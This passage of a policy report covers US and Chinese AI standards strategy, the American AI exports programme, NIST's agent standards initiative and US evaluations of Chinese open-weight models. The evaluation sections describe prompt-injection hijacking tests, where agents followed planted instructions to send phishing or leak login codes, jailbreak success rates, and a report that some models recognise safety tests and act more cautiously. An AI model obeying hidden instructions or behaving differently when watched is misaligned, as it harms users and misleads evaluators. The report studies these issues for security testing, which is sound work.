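- standards that reduce algorithmic bias and work across different systems;
- a unified system of standards for computing power;
- standards for the energy and water that AI uses.

Much of the Chinese plan resembles NIST's 2024 engagement plan, which also gave priority to security and wider participation. It differs more from US policy in 2025, when the White House had just told NIST to remove climate change and diversity from its risk framework, while China was offering to work on efficiency and bias. Just Security noted that the plan does not mention the United States or any other country and promises support for the Global South, which is good diplomacy in the ITU whatever the motive. A Chinese government brochure (2026) makes the same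 appeal by describing Chinese donations to the ITU for AI projects and training in developing countries.

Geopolitical Monitor, which publishes commentary on international affairs, interpreted the plan as part of a systematic effort to build Chinese preferences into institutions and lock in Chinese technology. It also contrasted the plan's language of openness with Beijing's strict control of information at home. That criticism is fair, since China requires domestic AI services to respect "core socialist values". But the standards proposals are too general to show whose technology would benefit. A unified system for computing power could help buyers combine chips from different makers, or it could suit Huawei's chips better than Nvidia's, depending on technical details that the plan does not contain.

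On the same day, Li proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. According to ANSI, it would coordinate work on AI, complement the UN, share Chinese advances and help stop a few countries or companies from monopolising the technology. China invited other governments to join the preparations. As described, it would be a governance body rather than a standards body, and the announcement would not give it a vote in ISO, IEC or the ITU. It could still affect their work if its members agreed on positions in advance or used its training programmes to prepare new delegates.

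The announcement left the most important questions open, including who would pay, how members would vote and whether the organisation would issue its own technical documents. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea in November 2025. It is unclear how far preparations had advanced by late 2026.

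## Promoting American technology as the world's standard

The United States can also influence AI standards through exports, without needing votes at standards bodies in Geneva. The Action Plan relies on this route when it predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

An American product can become a country's de facto standard through repeated purchases, a familiar pattern in computing. A health ministry that buys an American cloud service, for example, trains its staff on it and pays local firms to write software for it. Switching later would mean retraining the staff and rewriting the software, so the ministry tends to buy compatible products, and other suppliers adapt theirs to fit. The administration has tried to speed up this process with an export programme for complete AI systems and a NIST initiative on AI agents.

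### The export order

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House), on July 23, 2025, the day the Action Plan appeared. He wrote that the United States must ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". He expected this to strengthen alliances and secure the country's "continued technological dominance". He also wanted to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, an aim the Commerce Department repeated in a Federal Register notice (2025).

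The order gave the department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Officials asked the public for advice in October 2025 and opened the first call for proposals on April 1, 2026, more than eight months after the order. In the department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), an official connected the program with infrastructure built on American technology, standards and values. The department has since renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

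### What a package must contain

A full-stack export package covers every layer of an AI system, from chips to finished applications. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes exports, sets out the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that offers a package to foreign markets in general rather than to a particular buyer.

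| Layer | Examples | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | US manufacturing should account for at least 51% of the value |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | No member from a "country of concern" |
| Models | AI models and systems | US owners must hold at least 51% of the company with rights to the model |
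| Security | Protection for models and systems | No member from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for healthcare, education, farming or government | No member from a country of concern |

The legal category "country of concern" includes China. Companies based there, or controlled by its government or citizens, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners in any layer.

The hardware condition is hard to meet because only value from manufacturing in the United States counts, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. The department therefore treats 51% as a presumption, so it can reject a consortium that meets the threshold or select one that falls short.

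A separate rule lets a consortium include a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, if a qualifying American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. An open model from a French company could qualify, but one from DeepSeek or Alibaba could not. It is less clear how officials would treat an American model built by modifying a Chinese one.

### Who can apply and how officials choose

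Each consortium has an "anchor member", which submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, no foreign parent and experience of selling abroad. A consortium can have any number of members, but they must include the largest supplier in each layer. Foreign companies can join, and in exceptional cases one can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country.

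The consortium has to name its target markets and the foreign competitors there, explain how the package serves the national interest, and list the federal help it wants. The commerce secretary consults the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office, then decides whether to designate the package. Officials consider whether a proposal complies with the rules, along with the aims of Trump's order, national security, and cybersecurity, but they do not score or rank the proposals.

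The cybersecurity criterion is the programme's most direct link to technical standards. Officials look for packages that follow American standards such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. A foreign ministry that buys such a package would receive a system that American engineers had configured to NIST's guidance, and local technicians would learn that guidance to maintain it. But the department also accepts comparable frameworks that suit the target market, so a consortium selling in Europe could presumably use an ISO standard. The two NIST documents the criterion mentions cover information security in general rather than AI specifically.

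### What the government offers

American trade officials offer foreign buyers a menu of designated packages. A designated consortium can also get introductions to foreign officials, priority in the review of export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. In the Action Plan's description of the programme, quoted in *Promoting the Stack* by the think tank IAPS, the Export-Import Bank, the US International Development Finance Corporation, the US Trade and Development Agency and the State Department are to support deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

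Designation doesn't guarantee any of this help. The lenders apply their usual rules, the government may support a rival American bid, and the buyer can still say no. A consortium mainly gains faster handling by the bureaucracy, which could matter a good deal for chips that need a licence and much less for software that companies can already sell freely.

In June 2026, Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals companies would pursue anyway. The selection rules partly address this by favouring packages where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. However, officials can designate a package for any market, and they set no limit on the number of packages. Accepting every proposal in the national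 interest makes it hard to concentrate diplomats and money on the few contests that matter most.

### Packages and buyers by December 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as the department had expected, according to the news agency IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The number indicates interest among sellers, who had little to lose by applying, rather than demand abroad. Officials also warned that they lacked the staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy.

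The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. It announced the first 33 consortia on November 16, 139 days after the deadline. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the consortia, and some lead more than one, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

Salesforce, which sells business software, leads another consortium. Its package runs on the company's own cloud architecture and uses its Informatica software to manage data, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The models come from Salesforce and other developers, and customers use them through Agentforce, the company's platform for AI agents. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Designation may therefore do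 more to expand its existing business than to open new markets.

The department had apparently not announced a foreign purchase of any designated package by early December. It was due to open a second route on November 30 for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a particular deal and need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. That should make sales easier, but it weakens the idea of exporting a whole American system, because a buyer could take only American hardware and still run a Chinese model on it.

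The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out the largest recent deal, an agreement dated November 23 to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The department did not present the deal as part of the export programme, but it attached conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which its export control agency will monitor. Such conditions can spread American security practice as effectively as a formal standard, at least while the buyer needs American chips.

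### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

Agents are the only area where the Center has a public programme for turning American technology into standards, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it began in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: that people adopt agents with confidence, that agents work securely for their users, and that agents from different suppliers work together. The initiative's page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, adds the aim of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

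Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price and then places an order. Several things have to go right.

- Interoperability: the two agents need a common format for requests and replies, or engineers must build a separate connection for every pair of companies.
- Identity: the supplier needs to know which company the agent represents, and whether it has permission to spend that company's money.
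- Security: the purchasing agent must not obey a stranger's instructions hidden in a web page or an email that it reads along the way.

NIST began by asking for advice on these problems. In January 2026 the Center requested information on how to secure agents. In February NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The Center also planned meetings from April onwards on what was keeping particular industries from adopting AI. NIST's role in the initiative includes holding technical meetings and studying gaps in existing standards. In November NIST released a draft guide to attacks on AI systems, which covers some of the security problems. None of these documents is a technical standard, but they could supply material for one.

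Companies established common AI protocols without waiting for a ballot in SC 42 or help from the Center. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to give AI models a common way to use outside tools and data, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the following year. Google introduced a second protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 for communication between agents. Both now belong to projects at the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source software.

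The initiative therefore makes most sense as an attempt to support and secure what companies have already built. NIST promises to encourage "industry-led technical standards and open protocols", the supporting role it described for itself in 2019. Government scientists with long experience of digital identity can help with security problems in these protocols. The first version of the Model Context Protocol, for example, had no standard way to check a user's permissions, and its developers added one only in March 2025. A bank or hospital may also trust a protocol more once NIST has examined it.

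NIST says it chose agents because people and companies will not adopt them widely without confidence that they are secure and work together. Agents also suit an American bid for leadership because American companies wrote the leading protocols and few formal standards compete with them. A protocol also becomes more valuable as more people use it, unlike a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Competition with China probably played a part too, since Chinese officials had made agent protocols a priority for their own AI standards by December 2025.

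Anyone can use an open protocol, which is a drawback for those seeking dominance. Alibaba and Baidu both began supporting the Model Context Protocol in 2025, so a foreign company can use this American protocol with a Chinese model. The protocol could become the world's standard without bringing American developers any more customers. If its owners restricted who could use it, Chinese companies and others would have a strong reason to write their own.

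### When market share becomes a formal standard

Microsoft's attempt to make its document format an international standard is a good test of the Action Plan's claim. In the mid-2000s, Microsoft Office had more than 90% of the office software market, so its file formats were already de facto standards. But some public bodies, including the state of Massachusetts, had begun to ask for open formats that did not depend on one supplier. A rival format, OpenDocument, became an ISO/IEC standard in 2006.

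Microsoft responded by taking its new format, Office Open XML, to the industry association Ecma International, which approved it in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and IEC on a fast track. The draft failed its first ballot in September 2007. It needed support from two-thirds of the participating members that voted yes or no, but only 17 of 32 (53%) supported it. Negative votes made up 26% of all votes, above the one-quarter limit. National bodies sent thousands of comments.

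Several countries switched sides after a week of negotiations in Geneva and many changes to the text. The draft passed in 2008 with 75% of participating members in favor and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. Although offices in all four countries widely used Microsoft's software, their national standards bodies had not supported its format. Buyers could still choose another format after the vote, and the British government selected OpenDocument in 2014 for sharing editable documents.

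Market share helped Microsoft by giving other companies a practical reason to want a public description of the format and giving Microsoft a reason to spend heavily on the process. Microsoft still had to win a vote, and it had to give up some control over the text to do so.

A dominant company may not want a formal standard. Nvidia's CUDA software is the usual way to program AI chips, and Nvidia benefits from keeping it proprietary because programs written for CUDA do not run easily on competitors' chips. The United States still gains influence from CUDA, but Nvidia controls it and could change it for commercial reasons.

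Market share is also most useful in setting standards for file formats, protocols and interfaces, where products need to be compatible and popular ones are natural models. It helps much less with standards on risk management, bias or the social effects of AI, because a country can run its hospitals on American software and still want stricter rules for it. Many of SC 42's documents deal with subjects like these, and so do nearly all G7 and UN discussions of AI. The Action Plan's claim is therefore most convincing for agent protocols and weakest for the governance texts that the White House objected to most strongly.

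### Chinese open models and the fear of dependence

The claim also depends on the largest AI ecosystem being American at every layer. Chinese companies are strong competitors in open-weight models. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found in November 2025 that Chinese developers had received about 17% of downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on the site by January 2026. The Center also found that use of DeepSeek's models had grown rapidly.

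Downloads are a rough measure of use. One engineer's automated system can download the same model hundreds of times, while millions of people use ChatGPT without downloading anything. Many Chinese models also run on Nvidia chips and American software tools. Still, developers who adapt a Qwen model learn its formats and build on its strengths and weaknesses, which is how the White House expects American technology to spread. Another advantage of open models is that a supplier cannot easily take them back, since users already have copies.

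That advantage appeals to governments that worry about relying on the United States. France announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service by 2027. A government that objects to American video software would probably also be wary of using an American system to run its tax office.

Washington's export controls give buyers another reason for caution. A new rule that was due to take effect on November 19, three days after the first designations, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries present a higher than normal risk that chips will end up elsewhere. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they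 report certain information. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need Washington's permission for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without a licence.

The department had security reasons for the rule, which also restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But the rule makes it harder to argue that countries can depend on American technology to build their own AI industries. It may also push customers towards American cloud companies, which would increase both American market share and resentment of it.

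The administration replies that countries can control their own future without building everything themselves. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios argued that real sovereignty means owning and using the best available technology for a country's own people. He also presented the plan to include foreign "national champions" in American packages. This is a real concession, since it lets a partner country's own model or hardware take a central place in the system. But the foreign company can have that role only in its home market, and an American company still has to lead the consortium. An Indian developer, for example, could supply the model for a package in India but not for one in Kenya.

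## The Center's tests of Chinese AI models

While another part of the Commerce Department promoted American AI to foreign buyers, the Center tested competing Chinese open-weight models. It published five evaluations under its initials, CAISI, between September 2025 and July 2026. The leading American models were more capable in all five. The finding on cost reversed within seven months. Security results varied widely among Chinese developers, so a model's country of origin explains only part of them.

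| Published | Model | What the Center tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, political narratives, adoption | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 12, 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, political narratives, adoption | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
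| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind |
| July 8, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Capability, security, safeguards | Level with a US model from about six months earlier |
| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Cyber capability only | Well below the leading US models |

Developers in both countries have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are now mainly a historical record.

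### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The first evaluation followed the Action Plan's instruction to study Chinese models. The Center compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. The Center used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method), including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

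DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1, trailed the best American model most in software engineering and cyber tasks. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles, and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89%, about one point below the best American model.

Comparing V3.1 only with the best American model hides some good results. The earlier scores, which CAISI included in its December report on Kimi K2, show V3.1 slightly ahead of Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions (79.3% to 78.8%). V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on both sets of maths problems.

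The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking test, testers give an AI agent an ordinary task, such as handling email, and plant an instruction in the material to divert it. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instruction than agents running on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware, all in a simulated environment. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one attack, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

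The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the increase started from a low base. Queries through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, measure use more directly. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model the Center used for comparison.

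### The test for Communist Party narratives

For the political test, the Center wrote 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It asked them in English and Chinese and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Communist Party talking points. A model's score is the percentage of a question's talking points that its answer agrees with, averaged across questions.

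V3.1 endorsed 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, according to Ticong, while the American models endorsed 2% to 3%. In its announcement, NIST mentioned only that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many narratives as the American ones. By Ticong's figures, V3.1's rate in English was only about twice that of the American models.

The Center enlarged the question set for Kimi K2 Thinking and added Spanish and Arabic. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, close to R1-0528's result, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Center warned that these scores are not comparable with those in the first report, such as V3.1's 12%, which came from a different test.

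A test that scores agreement would presumably give a zero to a model that refuses to answer, even though refusing is also a form of censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the use of AI for influence operations, measures how often models comply with requests for political content. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The drop was less than 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models in the study.

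Other independent research supports the Center's main finding. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed significantly from those of a mostly Western group of models. Answers from the version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Ticong inferred from the Center's tests, which used locally run copies, that the censorship was built into the model. But the Amazon result suggests that the answers a buyer gets can still depend on who hosts the model and how.

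Chinese political framing can also appear in answers about other countries. In CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics abroad, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. The Center asked only about China, so it could not have detected this.

Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in several languages and found that some Chinese models criticise Beijing. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and called the violations extensively documented.

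None of the three evaluations the Center published in 2026 includes a political score. The Action Plan allows the Center to keep such results private, so it may have continued this testing without publishing the results.

### How far behind V4 was

The Center judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and the model had little immediate effect on the market. In its first month, it was downloaded from Hugging Face less than 5% as often as gpt-oss was in its first month. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Center tested in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains, was a bigger step.

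| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
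| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

Two of the test sets were not public, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps one of its sets of abstract puzzles "semi-private", meaning that a few outside organisations may have seen it. The Center built the other, PortBench, itself. A model receives a working command-line program and must rewrite it in another programming language. The score depends on how many hidden tests the new version passes.

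V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, showed almost the same pattern, so V4's larger gap on PortBench may exist because that test is better at separating the strongest models from the rest, rather than because DeepSeek trained V4 to do well on public tests.

To turn the scores into a single number, the Center adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success depends on the difference between them:

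*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The Center rates models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The Center then asked when American models had reached V4's level. It found that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

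In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert (2026), who write about open models, attributed most of the Center's large gap to three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The Center weighted the five domains equally, and V4 took only one test each in cyber and abstract reasoning. If those weights applied to just the nine tests in the table, the three would account for half of V4's overall score. The Center had also run only part of the cyber test on V4 and estimated the rest.

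The research group Epoch AI estimates the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months, using an index that combines a different set of benchmarks. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones in practice, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead. In response to the charge that it chose unfavourable tests, the Center says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That rules out picking tests after the fact, but another reasonable set of tests could still have produced a smaller gap.

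### How the Center compared costs

In 2025 the Center reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

By May 2026 DeepSeek had the advantage on cost. The Center compared DeepSeek's V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that performed about as well on public benchmarks without costing much more per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive.

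The range was wide because the cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses and on their price. Per million tokens, V4 cost $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for reused stored input, and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075, and $4.50 for the same categories. The examples below apply these prices to invented tasks.

| Invented task | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
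| Both models read 2,000 new tokens and write 10,000 | 4.7 cents | 3.8 cents |
| The same question, but V4 writes 15,000 tokens | 4.7 cents | 5.6 cents |
| An agent reads 50,000 new tokens, rereads 1 million and writes 10,000 | 15.8 cents | 13.6 cents |

V4 is 18% cheaper in the first example and 20% more expensive in the second, only because it writes a longer answer in the second. In the third, it benefits from DeepSeek's low price for stored input, which matters for agents because they process their earlier work again at every step.

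For each benchmark, the Center averaged the cost over the tasks that both models solved. This is a fair way to compare the price of a correct answer, but it leaves out what a user would spend on failed attempts.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the later reports and gives the least support to broad claims about Chinese models. The Center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it on June 16. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On cyber tasks it was about level with Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

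For the hijacking test, the Center put 31 publicly known attacks into emails, calendar events and documents, and used the best ones against each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. The Center also used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the Center used a jailbreak. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, perhaps because none of those tasks was openly malicious. It also answered sensitive questions about biology far more often than the American models did.

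Two weeks later the Center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

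The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test is weak evidence that K3 could succeed against a company with a competent security team.

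### Objections to the tests

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models without the usual safeguards, called the 2025 report a political "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to servers in China, and downloading the model, which people can run without sending data to anyone. He also pointed out that the report contains no evidence of a backdoor, though Lutnick had specifically told the Center to look for one.

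Hartford is right about backdoors, although the published tests were not designed to find them. The Center ran DeepSeek's models itself, so his distinction between the app and the download doesn't rebut the hijacking results. An agent running on a company's own computer can still follow an instruction hidden in an email and send out a password.

A better objection is that the security tests in the GLM-5.2 report ran American models with extra safeguards and Chinese models without any. The Center reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models through the cloud, where the companies can add filters and other safeguards around the model. It explained that customers would receive each product this way, and warned that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services might produce different results. The comparison is useful to a company choosing what to install, but it cannot show whether American developers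 trained the underlying models to be safer.

For capability tests, however, the Center switched off the American models' added safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports therefore show what the strongest American models can do, which may be more than the public can get from them.

Critics also questioned the Center's harness, the program an agent needs to run commands and receive the results. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, argued that a weak harness had understated DeepSeek's score on SWE-bench Verified by a wide margin. The Center acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It uses the same simple harness and token limits for every model, which makes comparisons consistent but could disadvantage a model trained to work in a different harness. The Center partly allowed for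 this with GLM-5.2 by using Z.ai's own prompt for maths, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

Lambert and Brand also found problems with the adoption figures. The Center's download totals for OpenAI included GPT-2, which predates ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand's own count differed greatly from the Center's. It excluded such old models, compressed copies and suspicious daily spikes, some of more than 10 million downloads.

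Hartford also complained that nobody had tested American models for American bias. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* reports a test of 100 questions on sensitive US topics, which found no significant differences between the models, including both versions of R1. This partly answers his complaint, but the method flags models that differ from the others, so it would miss a bias they all share.

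The official presentation gave critics much to object to. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A 35% cost advantage for one small model and near-equal scores in science and general knowledge are weak support for the claim of dominance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that takes a hard line on China, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. Its *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) treated DeepSeek's rapid progress as a warning and called for broader export controls.

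The Center's later reports were more restrained. In them, the Center reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, described GLM-5.2's security as "mixed", and put its main technical caveats in the text. Those choices are hard to explain if its scientists were only producing material for Lutnick.

### Chinese weaknesses or open-weight weaknesses

Hartford argued that open models generally have fewer layers of safety than proprietary ones, so DeepSeek's weaknesses were not specifically Chinese. He also said the Center had compared DeepSeek with no other open model, which was wrong, because the test included gpt-oss. But NIST's announcement gives no separate hijacking or jailbreaking figures for gpt-oss, and the open-weight models in the 2026 security tests all seem to have been Chinese. The headline results therefore cannot separate the effect of a model being Chinese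 from the effect of its being open.

Open weights clearly create one weakness, since anyone who runs such a model can remove its tendency to refuse, however carefully the developer trained it. The Center made this point in the GLM-5.2 report and described its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. An American open-weight model would have the same weakness.

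Resistance to hijacking seems to depend more on the developer. DeepSeek's models did badly in 2025, but GLM-5.2 is also Chinese and open-weight, and public attacks never succeeded against it. A buyer could reasonably reject R1 on security grounds, but the next Chinese model may not be as easy to hijack.

Political censorship is more closely connected with China, because Chinese law regulates what AI models may say. How much models censor still varies with the developer, the language and the host.

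### Chinese and American models in late 2026

In late 2026 the strongest models are still American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the Center had stopped publishing its research by November, so outsiders have had to rely on other evaluators for newer models.

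It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert noted that it widened over time in the Center's V4 analysis. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro separately, found that open models had moved closer to closed ones in cyber capability during 2026. The findings may differ because the British one covers only cyber tasks, while the Center's covers five domains.

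Chinese companies now compete most strongly on price. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reports an August 2026 estimate by the research firm Artificial Analysis that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost 3 cents per test, compared with 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Unlike the Center's comparisons, these figures do not match models of similar ability, but they do show that the 2025 headline about DeepSeek's high costs describes the current market poorly.

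Buyers still need outside safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. Outside tests also have limits. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test, its safety score will be too favourable.

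### Measurement methods and standards

Lutnick credited his department with "setting the standards" when he announced the first DeepSeek results. But the Center had published an evaluation. No standards body had approved it, and it set no level that a model had to reach. Other laboratories also cannot repeat a test such as PortBench while its tasks remain private.

The Center's methods could still contribute to a standard. Its token budget, for example, lets testers give different models a comparable amount of work. The budget counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. A standard could require every evaluator to report such a budget, along with the harness, safeguards and margin of error. According to NIST, the international network that the United States helped found in 2024 has also published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement.

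Reporting rules would probably last longer than a list of approved benchmarks. An SC 42 project can take three years, and the best models had almost perfect scores on the Center's maths tests by spring 2026. Reporting rules would also address discrepancies between published results. The Center reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench on July 8, but the joint report with Britain listed 24% on July 23. American experts could propose such rules to SC 42, where Chinese experts have led work on a related document about classification models.

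## What the United States did in international bodies in 2025 and 2026

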